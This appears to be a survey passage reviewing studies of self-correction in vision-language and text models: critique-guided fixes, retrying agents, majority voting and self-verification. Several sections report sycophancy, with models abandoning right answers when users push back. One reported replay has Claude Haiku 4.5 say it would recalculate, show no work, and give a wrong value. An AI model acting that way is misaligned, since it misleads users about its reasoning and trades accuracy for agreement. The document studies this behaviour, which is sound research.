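*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five text models whether each of their first answers was correct. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers and corrected between 16.8% (Llama) and 41.3% (DeepSeek-R1) of their wrong ones. Random choice among the remaining options would have corrected 33.3%, so GPT-4o, at 33.4%, did no better than chance. For the weaker models in particular, this perfect feedback helped mainly by stopping them from changing right answers to wrong ones.

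### When the critique explains the error

A critique can also say what is wrong. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *VISCO*, collected 1,645 answers from seven VLMs, each with a chain of thought of up to five sentences. Human annotators marked every sentence as right or wrong and explained each error. Other models then had to correct the answers, using either the human critique or one that they had written themselves. Wu and colleagues scored 23 VLMs by correction gain, the fix rate minus the break rate, in percentage points:

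| Model | With human critique | With own critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 2.3 | −17.9 |

When using their own critiques, eight of the 18 general-purpose open-weight models changed a larger fraction of right answers to wrong than of wrong answers to right. Wu and colleagues conclude that critique is the bottleneck, because the best models correct most errors when given a good critique. However, a human explanation of an error can come close to giving the answer, for example by noting that a step misread the third bar of a chart as 40 when it is 60.

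A positive correction gain does not guarantee higher accuracy, because it gives equal weight to the share of wrong answers fixed and the share of right answers broken (the break rate). About 69% of the answers in VISCO were right to begin with, so InternVL2-76B, with a gain of 11.7 points, would lower overall accuracy if its break rate were above about 9%. The models also mostly reviewed answers from other models. Tsui found that text models have more trouble correcting errors in their own output, so VISCO may overstate how well models correct their own answers.

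Paik and colleagues reached a different view of the bottleneck. They took 100 text-only and 100 visual mathematics problems, collected a solution to each from four models, and had 17 VLMs review the solutions step by step. GPT-4o, acting as judge, decided whether a review had missed the error, detected it, or repaired the whole solution. The first three columns are percentages of the wrong solutions, and the last is a percentage of the right ones:

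| Model | Missed errors | Detected errors | Full repairs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 84.4 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.8 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 22.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.0 | 72.1 | 19.0 | 6.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 15.6 | 84.4 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 20.3 | 79.7 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 22.1 | 77.9 | 10.5 | 33.0 |

Here, models seem to detect errors more easily than they repair them. GPT-4o flagged 84% of the wrong solutions but fully repaired only 35% of those. For 10 of the 14 open-weight models, the false-alarm rate was higher than the rate of full repairs. A model can also flag many wrong solutions without being able to tell them from right ones. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B flagged 64% of wrong solutions and 76% of right ones, so a flag from this model was slightly better evidence that a solution was right. The results are also less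 reliable because the judge agreed with human ratings only 72% of the time.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they define detection and repair differently. Working out what is wrong is part of the critique in VISCO but mostly part of the repair in MMRefine. This fits the results of Liao and colleagues, in which models told only whether their answers were correct repaired about 15% of their errors in one round. GPT-4o, when given an explanation, corrected about three quarters. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that diagnosis is the hardest part. GPT-4o's own critiques in VISCO show a similar pattern, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 63.0 for identifying wrong answers but only 39.8 for identifying wrong steps and explaining them correctly.

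MMRefine can also be used to test whether a model's success with supplied solutions predicts its success with its own answers. If every false alarm turned a right answer into a wrong one, the rates in the table would change accuracy on MathVista by +7.5 points for GPT-4o, +2.8 for Claude, −3.0 for Gemini and −10.5 for Llama. The actual changes were in the same directions but much smaller, at +0.7, +0.2, −1.0 and −1.1. One possible reason is that three quarters of the solutions in MMRefine came from other models, and a model may change its own answers less often. The problems also differ, and a false alarm doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

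### Why errors of perception are harder to catch

In VISCO, GPT-4o's critiques scored 55.7 on reasoning tasks and 46.8 on perception tasks, such as reading text or judging where objects are. Human annotators did slightly better on perception (88.5) than on reasoning (84.6). Wu and colleagues examined 100 poor critiques by hand. Even on reasoning tasks, 38% of the failures came from perception alone, and another 22% from perception and reasoning together.

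Visual problems are harder for the closed models in MMRefine too. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of full repairs exceeded its false-alarm rate by 45.1 points on text-only problems, but on visual problems it was 8.8 points lower. Paik and colleagues report that some small models handled spatial errors better than the closed ones. For example, LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 26.9% and Gemini 23.1%. But these percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that there were only 26 such errors and that the two models differed by a single solution.

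Wu and colleagues also found that models call answers wrong too rarely. LLaVA-v1.6-34B did so for 5.7% of its inputs, although about 31% of the answers were wrong. The models He and colleagues tested, by contrast, readily abandoned right answers, but they had been told to improve their answers, whereas models tested on VISCO are asked to judge each step. This suggests that models tend to approve an answer when asked to judge it and to change it when asked to improve it.

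Wu and colleagues devised a procedure called LookBack to make the critiques more independent of the original reasoning. The model turns each factual claim in the reasoning into a question, answers these questions from the image, and then writes its critique. LookBack raised GPT-4o's correction gain from 28.8 to 34.9 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 24.9 to 36.4. It helped least with logical errors, which no single question about the image can expose.

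### Agents that retry

Agents that use tools can see the result of an attempt before they try again. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) tested an agent on ten image tasks, such as blurring the smallest object, with 200 images per task. Google's Gemini model planned the steps, and software for detecting objects and editing images carried them out. A second copy of Gemini compared the result with the instruction and, if it was wrong, sent the planner an explanation. This assisted loop allowed up to five attempts.

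The agent succeeded on about 62% of tasks at the first attempt, 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth. Dixit describes this as saturation after three retries, but success was still rising by about two points per attempt. Dixit also reports that the agent later corrected 25% to 33% of failed tasks, which does not fit the other figures, because a rise from 62% to 79% means it corrected about 45% of its initial failures. In Dixit's classification, the most common failure was losing track of the instruction (28%), ahead of failing to detect an object (22%). This is weak evidence that perception matters less for agents, because the study tested one agent and used another model to judge success.

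### Newer models

Models have become better at detecting wrong answers since GPT-4V. In *MM-CRITIC*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge 4,471 responses to image tasks as correct or incorrect. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 90.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.5%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 83.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.1%. The correct labels came from GPT-4o, which was given the reference answers. Even 90% accuracy may not be enough for self-correction. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. The judge will flag nine of the 10 incorrect answers, along with nine of the 90 correct ones.

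*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) tested 11 recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, pictures that encode a word or phrase, and looked for in-line corrections by comparing the first candidate answer in each visible chain of thought with the final answer. For all 11 models, the final answers were more accurate than the first candidates. Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 50.0% to 58.4%, correcting 22.8% of its wrong candidates and replacing 5.9% of its right ones with wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 14.6% to 19.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash only from 42.2% to 42.8%. GPT-5.5's rise from 8.1% to 13.5% fits a sample of just 37 puzzles, which would make it a gain of two puzzles. These gains do not show an advantage over single-pass answering, because a first candidate is often a passing idea that the model would not have given as its answer.

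The same models often noticed a problem without solving it. When their chain of thought explicitly mentioned a conflict between the candidate and the clues, they made no effective revision afterwards in 33% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. To test whether the earlier reasoning hindered revision, Guo and colleagues restarted models from the point where they had noticed a conflict while holding a wrong candidate. The models received either their earlier reasoning or only a summary of the evidence and the conflict. Without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong candidate in 9.1% of 44 cases, down from 47.7%. But it reached the right answer in only 15.9%, up from 11.4%, so it mostly exchanged one wrong answer for another. The summary-only restart also caused more errors when the candidate had been right. Better information about the picture helped more. On 100 puzzles, a written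 list of observations about the image raised accuracy by 10 points for Qwen 3.8 Max, 14 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 16 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The newest closed models tested on second-turn review of image questions in these studies are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest open-weight models are from the Qwen2.5-VL generation. None of the studies tests such a review, neutral or otherwise, on GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5, or Qwen3.5 and its successors. *RefineBench* (2025) noted that no existing multi-turn benchmark for VLMs explicitly tested self-refinement.

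The most relevant results for the newest models come from a task without images. *SIRIS* (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether errors in a simulator undermined a recommendation based on it, then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, for a net gain of only 2.

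## When a user keeps questioning the answer

Users who doubt an answer usually write "are you sure?" or "that's wrong", sometimes several times in a row, rather than asking for a neutral review. If the model then changes its answer, it may have found an error, or it may only be responding to the user's doubt. A flip rate, the share of answers that change, counts both cases. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) divide the changes by outcome, calling a change from wrong to right a correction and a change from right to wrong a capitulation. Their correction and capitulation rates are therefore the fix rate and the break rate after a challenge.

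However, the accuracy of a revised answer does not show why the model changed it. A model that always agrees with the user will appear to correct itself whenever the user is right, and a model that rechecks its work can still make a new mistake.

Pressure from users lowered the accuracy of earlier VLMs. In *Calling a Spade a Heart* (2025), flatly denying the model's answer reduced average accuracy on eight image benchmarks for every model tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Shi and colleagues found that users can also help by telling Qwen3-VL models to re-examine the image.

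### Up to ten challenges in a row

In *Just Keep Prompting*, Moezzi, Galoaa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B questions about video clips from the STAR benchmark, then challenged each answer up to ten times. In some runs, the user flatly disagreed, saying "No, I disagree. I do not think that is correct." In others, the user repeatedly asked "Are you sure about your previous answer?" In the rest, the user summarised the model's reasoning before asking it to reconsider. There were 720 runs, covering 80 questions with each of the three kinds of challenge on each of the three models.

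Overall accuracy changed only modestly between the first answer and the last, but individual runs switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right, many of them repeatedly. Qwen3-VL-30B had the highest final accuracy, though flat disagreement could leave it confident in a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was comparatively stable but used many tokens, and GPT-4o switched back and forth the most. Moezzi and colleagues conclude that repeated questioning has limited benefits and often destabilises a model instead of helping it reason.

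It is unclear how much of the switching the challenges caused, because all 720 runs used one of the three kinds of challenge and in none did the model simply answer again without being challenged. Even a small chance of switching adds up over a long conversation. A model with a 5% chance of changing its answer at each turn will change it at least once in about 40% of ten-turn runs.

A comparison of first and last answers also misses everything in between. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, sorted the paths that answers take into seven classes. Their questions were text-only, and each run began with a right answer and continued through eight challenges. In the examples below, R is a right answer and W a wrong one:

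| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No flip | The answer stays right | RRRRRRRRR |
| Immediate recovery | Wrong for one round, then right again | RRWRRRRRR |
| Delayed recovery | Wrong for at least two rounds, then right again | RRWWWRRRR |
| Delayed sustained | Becomes wrong after the first round and stays wrong | RRRWWWWWW |
| Terminal capitulation | Becomes wrong only in the last two rounds | RRRRRRRWW |
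| Double flip | Becomes wrong, recovers, becomes wrong again | RRWWRRWWW |
| Oscillating | Changes between right and wrong at least three times | RWRWRRWRR |

A run with no flip and a run with a delayed recovery look identical if only the first and last answers are compared, but a user who stopped asking halfway through the second could leave with a wrong answer. The classes also overlap, because a double flip contains three changes and therefore fits the definition of oscillating. Since every run starts with a right answer, there is no class for a mistake that the model permanently corrects.

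### A stability score that penalises corrections

The group behind *Just Keep Prompting* also runs a public leaderboard, Augmented Cognition Lab's *Gaslight Turing Test*, which ranks models by

score = final accuracy × (1 − flip rate)

Here the flip rate is the share of runs in which the answer changed at least once. The score rewards models that are both accurate and stable, but it counts a useful correction as instability. Suppose a model starts with 60% of its answers right, never breaks a right answer, and fixes a share x of all questions. Its score is

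(0.6 + x)(1 − x)

A model that starts at 60% accuracy scores 60% if it fixes none of its errors and 64% if it fixes half of them (x = 0.2). If it fixes all of them (x = 0.4), its final accuracy is 100%, but its score is back at 60%. A model that starts at 65% and never changes an answer would rank above it in all three cases.

The flip rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another and runs that end on the answer they started with. Reporting separately how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong would avoid these problems.

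### Replaying an answer with and without the challenge

To find out what a challenge does, an experimenter needs to know what the model would have done without it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this for text-only tasks with a procedure called SycoLens. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy.) Each replay contains a question, an answer that the model has already given, and a follow-up message made up of one challenging line and a request to answer again. The control deletes the challenging line and leaves the rest exactly as it was. The effect of the line is then

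Δ = (share of answers that change with the line) − (share that change without it)

averaged over the questions.

The control has to include the earlier answer because its presence makes the model much less likely to change its answer. On hard arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers in the control, whereas independent answers would have differed from the earlier ones 27% to 41% of the time. Using independent answers as the baseline would therefore make the effect of the challenge look much smaller than it is.

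Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays with eleven closed models. One set of questions consisted of 240 short moral stories, for which they measured only whether the model's verdict moved. Some challenges stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the answer without offering an alternative. How far a model moved under one kind said almost nothing about how far it moved under the other. The average rank correlation between the two kinds was −0.01, compared with 0.82 among the opinions and 0.88 among the civil disputes. Four models show the difference (effects in percentage points):

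| Model | "I'm fairly confident" of the opposite verdict | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Asking only "Are you sure?" changed models' results by less than three points on average. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict only twice in 24,000 replays of its first answers, both times after that question.

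Answer consistency was a good predictor of when a model would yield to a challenge. When a model's repeated answers to a story were divided, a challenge moved it 37 to 40 points more than when they all agreed. Models always gave the same verdict on most stories, so an average over all stories understates how easily a model yields when its answers are divided.

### Recomputing or just switching

The moral stories had no answer key, so a changed verdict could not count as a correction or a capitulation. To distinguish the two, Huang and Zhang used arithmetic, again in text only. Six models had to follow a short program that updates two counters and say whether one counter ended above or below a threshold.

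Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation. It wrote out intermediate values in 15% of its control replies, and in 70% to 91% of its replies to four of the six civil challenges. Of the replies with written work, 85% to 94% ended on the correct side. After a fairly confident opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly just switched answers. It did so 98% of the time when it replied to the same opinion without visible work, and overall it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one replay, the counter's true value was 87, and Haiku had correctly placed it below 93.5. After the user disagreed, Haiku said it would recalculate carefully, showed no calculation, and reported a value of 94, just over the threshold. After "Are you sure?", however, it gave up wrong answers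 more readily than right ones.

Written reasoning can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. When Huang and Zhang inserted a derivation with one corrupted step into Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, the model was 29 to 41 points less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer under a dispute than when the answer appeared without a derivation. This is a possible drawback of summarising a model's reasoning back to it, as Moezzi and colleagues did. However, *Who Flips?* (2026), a text-only study of seven models, found that they changed their answers more often when the counterargument was presented as their own.

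### The same test with images

Jawaid and colleagues used a similar control for VLMs. A program drew their images, such as stacks of blocks, gear trains and folded shapes, and computed the right answers from the same data. Ten models accessed online answered questions about these images. They then showed each model its answer again, followed by one of three challenges: "Actually the answer is X", the same claim with a reason, or "Are you sure about that? I think it might be different." X was false if the model had been right and true if it had been wrong. In the control, the user wrote only "Please give your final answer."

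The table gives each model's accuracy in the main single-turn test, and its capitulation and correction rates after subtracting the control (all in %):

| Model | Accuracy | Capitulation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.9 | 6.2 | 15.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 57.1 | 10.8 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.0 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.4 | 37.9 | 58.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47.7 | 49.2 | 45.0 |
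| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 43.2 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.1 | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.0 | 64.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.2 | 66.4 | 53.3 |
| Inkling | 41.3 | 72.8 | 58.2 |

A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it keeps its right answers when questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 changed far more of its right answers. Stability on text tasks doesn't guarantee stability on image tasks either. Claude Opus 5 never changed its verdicts on the moral stories when users contradicted them, but it changed over a third of its right answers here. The tasks and wordings also differed, so the images may not be the reason.

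Two of the three challenges supplied the right answer and the model only had to repeat it, so the corrections are not evidence of successful self-reflection. A model that could tell true claims from false ones would accept the true ones much more often. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol come closest to this, with correction rates 17 and 20 points above their capitulation rates. For six of the ten models, the capitulation rate was higher. Jawaid and colleagues caution against comparing the two rates because they cover different questions, and the questions a model got wrong are probably harder. The challenge that names no answer also biases the comparison, because any wrong answer counts as a capitulation but only the right one counts as a correction.

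In the control, where the user merely asked for a final answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash corrected a surprisingly high share of its wrong answers, about 22%, and changed only about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. After a challenge, it corrected 37.5% of its wrong answers. A plain request to answer again may therefore be quite useful, though part of the gain may be an artefact of the scoring. The scoring program marks a reply as wrong if it contains no readable answer, and Jawaid and colleagues report that a length limit cut off many of Gemini's replies in a related experiment. Some of the corrections may be answers that Gemini only finished on the second turn.

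Models also differed in which kinds of answers they abandoned. Each image came with five questions, ranging from simple observation, such as counting the blocks in a stack, to predicting what would happen if part of the scene changed. Before the control was subtracted, Grok 4.6 abandoned 2.3% of its right answers to the simplest questions and 26.4% of those to the hardest, while Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned about 70% of both. Grok seems to abandon answers more often when it is less certain, as the models did on the moral stories.

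A user could not detect any of this from the model's stated confidence. In another experiment, models saw three identical answers, supposedly from other models, that contradicted their own. GPT-5.6 Luna's capitulation rate rose 61 points above its control, but its average confidence went up by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results may not hold for models that think at length, because Jawaid and colleagues set reasoning to "none" or "low" for nine of the ten models.

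### When a flip has little to do with the image

A model may change its answer without reconsidering it or agreeing with the user. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, asked 13 VLMs whether images showed morally wrong behaviour, then disagreed with each answer once. In one dataset, MM-MoralBench, Qwen2-VL-2B first chose "morally wrong" for 27% of the images, then for all of them after the disagreement. Half of the images had that label, so its accuracy had to be 50%, whatever the images showed. Several models became more accurate on this dataset after the challenge, but most remained below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

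On the other dataset, Moralise, InternVL3.5-38B reversed 65.6% of its judgments and GPT-4o reversed only 2.5%, excluding cases where a model gave no clear verdict. But GPT-4o was the least stable model in *Just Keep Prompting*, so its stability after one challenge on a moral question with two possible answers does little to predict how it handles ten challenges on a video.

Rabby and colleagues found that models that corrected more of their errors also tended to introduce more. They then prompted models to reason step by step from what is visible in the image. In the best case on Moralise, this cut the flip rate from 27.0% to 0.7%, so the model could have corrected almost no errors either.

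## Reflection compared with taking several independent answers

A user could put the same question to the model in several new conversations and see which answer comes up most often, instead of asking it to review an answer. Both approaches take more computation than answering once. Rounds of review must run in sequence because each builds on the last, while the repeated questions are independent and can run in parallel. If repeated questions raise accuracy more than a review does for the same amount of computation, there is little reason to ask for the review.

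### How voting and self-verification work

In a majority vote, also called self-consistency, the model answers the same question N times, each time without access to its other answers. A program extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one.

Self-verified best-of-N starts with the same N responses, but asks the model to choose the best one instead of counting answers. The model receives the question and all N responses in one prompt. This takes N + 1 calls, and the last one has a long input.

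Suppose an image shows three chairs, and five samples give the counts three, two, three, four and three, so the majority vote is "three". If each sample has a 60% chance of being "three" and a 20% chance each of being "two" or "four", a vote over five samples is right about 77% of the time, with ties broken at random. Voting therefore makes the answer both more stable and more accurate than a single sample.

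Now suppose the encoder has lost most of the detail of one of the three chairs, and the five samples are two, two, three, two and two. The majority vote returns "two", which is wrong. If the model outputs "two" 80% of the time and "three" otherwise, a vote over five samples returns "two" 94% of the time. Voting makes the answer more consistent but lowers the chance that it is right from 20% to 6%.

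Voting makes the model's most common answer, right or wrong, even more common, and it works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. If all the wrong answers in the first example had been "two", the vote would have been right only 68% of the time.

Self-verification could correct the second example by picking the lone "three", but it could also reject a correct majority. A verifier that chose at random would be right as often as a single sample, so a score well below that level means the selection step is reducing accuracy.

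Both methods can return only answers that appear in the samples. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of producing at least one right answer in eight samples. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, solving each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation.

### Voting against self-verification

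Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, compared these methods on five VLMs trained with reinforcement learning and on Qwen2-VL-2B, which had no such training. They used 754 geometry questions from GeoQA170K and 1,000 questions from MathVista. The single-pass baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The other methods used four or eight samples, and the verifier worked either with or without the image. The table shows accuracy (%) on GeoQA with four samples:

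| Model | Greedy | Majority vote | Self-verification, with image | Self-verification, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 30.2 | 28.9 | 28.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.2 | 44.6 | 43.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 46.4 | 27.5 | 31.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 52.1 | 44.3 | 46.2 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

Voting over several independent answers beat greedy decoding for all six models, by 3.0 points on average, but used four times as many calls. With VL-Rethinker-7B, which had been trained to reflect, voting got 14 more of the 754 questions right than greedy decoding did, while self-verification with the image got one fewer right.

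Voting beat self-verification with the image in 19 of 20 comparisons, using one fewer call. The comparisons covered the five models trained with reinforcement learning, on two tests and at two sample sizes. Voting's margin ranged from 0.4 to 3.2 points for VL-Rethinker-7B and from 15.9 to 24.8 points for VLAA-Thinker-3B.

VLAA-Thinker-3B did far worse than picking at random from its own answers should have done. With eight samples, its self-verified accuracy dropped further, to 23.5%, while its accuracy with voting rose to 48.3%. Wu, Li and colleagues attribute such losses to the models' tendency to solve the question again instead of choosing a numbered response, as the prompt told them to. Part of the drop may therefore come from replies that named no usable choice, which would be a failure to follow instructions more than one of judgement.

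### Does the verifier do better without the image?

Wu, Li and colleagues also report that the verifier does better when it cannot see the image. Their results do not support this as a general claim. In the table above, the version with the image is ahead for four of the six models. Over all 20 comparisons for the models trained with reinforcement learning, the text-only verifier won ten, the verifier with the image won nine, and one was a tie:

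| Test and number of samples | Better with image | Better without | Tie | Average change without image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA, 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | +0.9 |
| GeoQA, 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 | +0.9 |
| MathVista, 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| MathVista, 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1.4 |

The average difference is 0.1 points, and almost all of the text-only advantage on GeoQA comes from VLAA-Thinker-3B, the model whose scores collapsed. The results therefore support only the weaker finding that the image did not help verification on average. This is surprising for questions about diagrams, but a verifier can partly manage without the image because the responses describe the figure and it can pick the answer that most of them share.

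### What the "aha moments" can show

An "aha moment" is an in-line check in which the model appears to notice a mistake. To find these moments, Wu, Li and colleagues asked a GPT-4o model whether each response contained a strong example of backtracking (changing approach after an error or dead end) or verification (systematically checking a step). A routine check of a correct step therefore counts as much as a real correction. In the prompt, they also described these behaviours as beneficial and encouraged the GPT-4o model to look for others, which may have raised the count.

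They then computed two measures. The first is how often a selected response is right, given that it contains an aha moment. For each model they report only the selection method with the highest value. The second applies when the selected response is wrong, and is the chance that one of the unselected responses has both an aha moment and the right answer. The table adds the overall GeoQA accuracy of the same selection method for comparison, on the assumption that the measures come from the four-sample GeoQA runs (all in %):

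| Model | Right, given an aha moment | Right overall, same method | Right aha response left unselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 28.1 | 31.0 | 2.7 |
| R1-VL-7B | 49.5 | 44.6 | 4.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 48.4 | 45.1 | 5.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 49.5 | 49.7 | 13.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 65.5 | 61.9 | 19.5 |

Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that aha moments, in which a model rethinks its answer, do not lead to higher accuracy. But responses with an aha moment were more accurate than average for three models and less accurate for two. This isn't good evidence of a benefit, because reporting the best method for each model raises their measured accuracy. Even a clear difference would not show that rethinking caused it. If models rethink more often on hard questions, responses with an aha moment could be less accurate than average even when rethinking helps.

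The second measure mostly reflects how well the selection worked. A low value may mean that aha moments are rare or that correct answers are rare. If VL-Rethinker-7B's 19.5% refers to its majority votes, a perfect selector could have answered another 7% of all questions correctly by choosing from those responses, about four times the gain from voting. Neither measure is a fix rate or a break rate, because neither includes the model's answer before the aha moment.

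### Voting against a second-turn review

Self-verification only selects among finished answers. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, compared voting with self-refinement, in which the model criticises its answer and rewrites it until it finds nothing to improve or reaches a limit. Accuracy (%) on MathVista was:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Majority vote | Self-refinement |
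|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.3 | 69.7 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Mulberry-8B | 59.7 | 62.1 | 70.6 | 57.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 63.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.1 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 73.0 |

Voting worked much better than self-refinement for the three open-weight models, but self-refinement worked better for the two closed ones. The same split appeared on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, where Claude 3 Haiku replaced GPT-4o mini. Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at criticising their own answers.

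The closed models' gains deserve some caution. The scores imply a sample of only 211 questions, so refinement beat voting by 11 questions for Gemini and 10 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini's gain is half as large when measured against a chain-of-thought baseline. The study also did not give the methods equal compute. Still, the gains are much larger than the changes of about a point that MMRefine found for closed models on the same benchmark.

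Ahmadpour and colleagues also argue that refinement suits perception errors because the model can look at the image again, while a vote only repeats the misreading. They base this argument on MMBench, a perception test, but give no refinement scores for it.

### When the samples share an error

There is better evidence that a majority vote can preserve a misreading. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) took a majority vote over three Gemini runs on questions about what a video implies but does not show directly. The vote scored 77.4%, below a single call (78.5%) and the best of the three runs (80.2%). Two or more runs often made the same mistake, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

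Many VLM errors come from misreading the image, which accounted for 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025). Voting still raised the same model's MathVista score by 11 points in the study by Ahmadpour and colleagues, so many of its errors must vary from sample to sample. *Diversity Matters* (2026) reports that voting generally helps VLMs less when their predictions depend more on each other. The exception was MATH-Vision, a harder mathematics test on which average accuracy was about 30% and the models may often have been guessing.

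Longer reasoning can make shared errors more common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same language models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, so agreement between samples was weaker evidence that they were right. Accuracy fell less than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome.

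### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair test gives reflection and independent answers the same amount of compute. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) does this by comparing one direct attempt with two parallel methods and one sequential method, at one, two or four times the compute of a single answer.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared sequential reasoning with parallel voting at equal token budgets, using five open-weight language models and three reasoning benchmarks. Chains that built on previous attempts beat voting in 95.6% of configurations. This is the strongest evidence against a general preference for voting, but it concerns language-model reasoning, where a second attempt does not depend on a compressed version of an image.

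*UniT* (2026) found a similar advantage in a model that generates images as well as text. On one benchmark, four images made in sequence matched the best of ten made in parallel. The model could inspect and edit each image, whereas a VLM reviewing an answer has no new image to inspect. *UniT* measured the budget by the number of generated images. None of the comparisons of voting and self-refinement on VLM question answering described above gave both methods equal budgets.

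### Combining votes with reflection

Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, combined voting and reflection in one score. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B so that its confidence, computed from its token probabilities, would better match its accuracy. The model then answers each question eight times, and every possible answer k receives

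score(k) = v(k) + 0.5 e(k) + 0.5 r(k) + 0.5 s(k)

Here v is the normalised vote, weighted by confidence, and e is the probability that an expert model assigns to answer k. The expert also critiques the first reasoning, and r is 1 if the model's revised answer is k. The term s is 1 if the model answers k when a decoding method contrasts the original image with a noisy copy. If the votes add up to one, the revised answer counts as much as four of the eight samples.

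The full system scored 79.5% on MathVista and 42.4% on MATH-Vision, compared with 69.8% and 30.1% for a majority vote of the untrained model. However, the system had help from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which acted as its expert. On a smaller set of MATH-Vision problems, voting scored 27.7%, the system with Gemini as expert scored 43.8%, and the system with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its own expert scored 32.6%. About 70% of the gain over voting therefore disappeared without the stronger expert, and some of the rest may come from the extra training.

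The methods also used different amounts of computation. Besides its eight samples, the system generates a revised answer and a contrastive answer, and makes expert calls for planning, voting and criticism. More votes would not have closed the gap, since voting levelled off at about 35% with up to 32 samples, while the full system passed 45%.

Confidence weighting probably contributed little by itself. DeepConf, an existing method that uses it, beat plain voting on only one of the four benchmarks that Du and colleagues used. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat plain voting after statistical correction.

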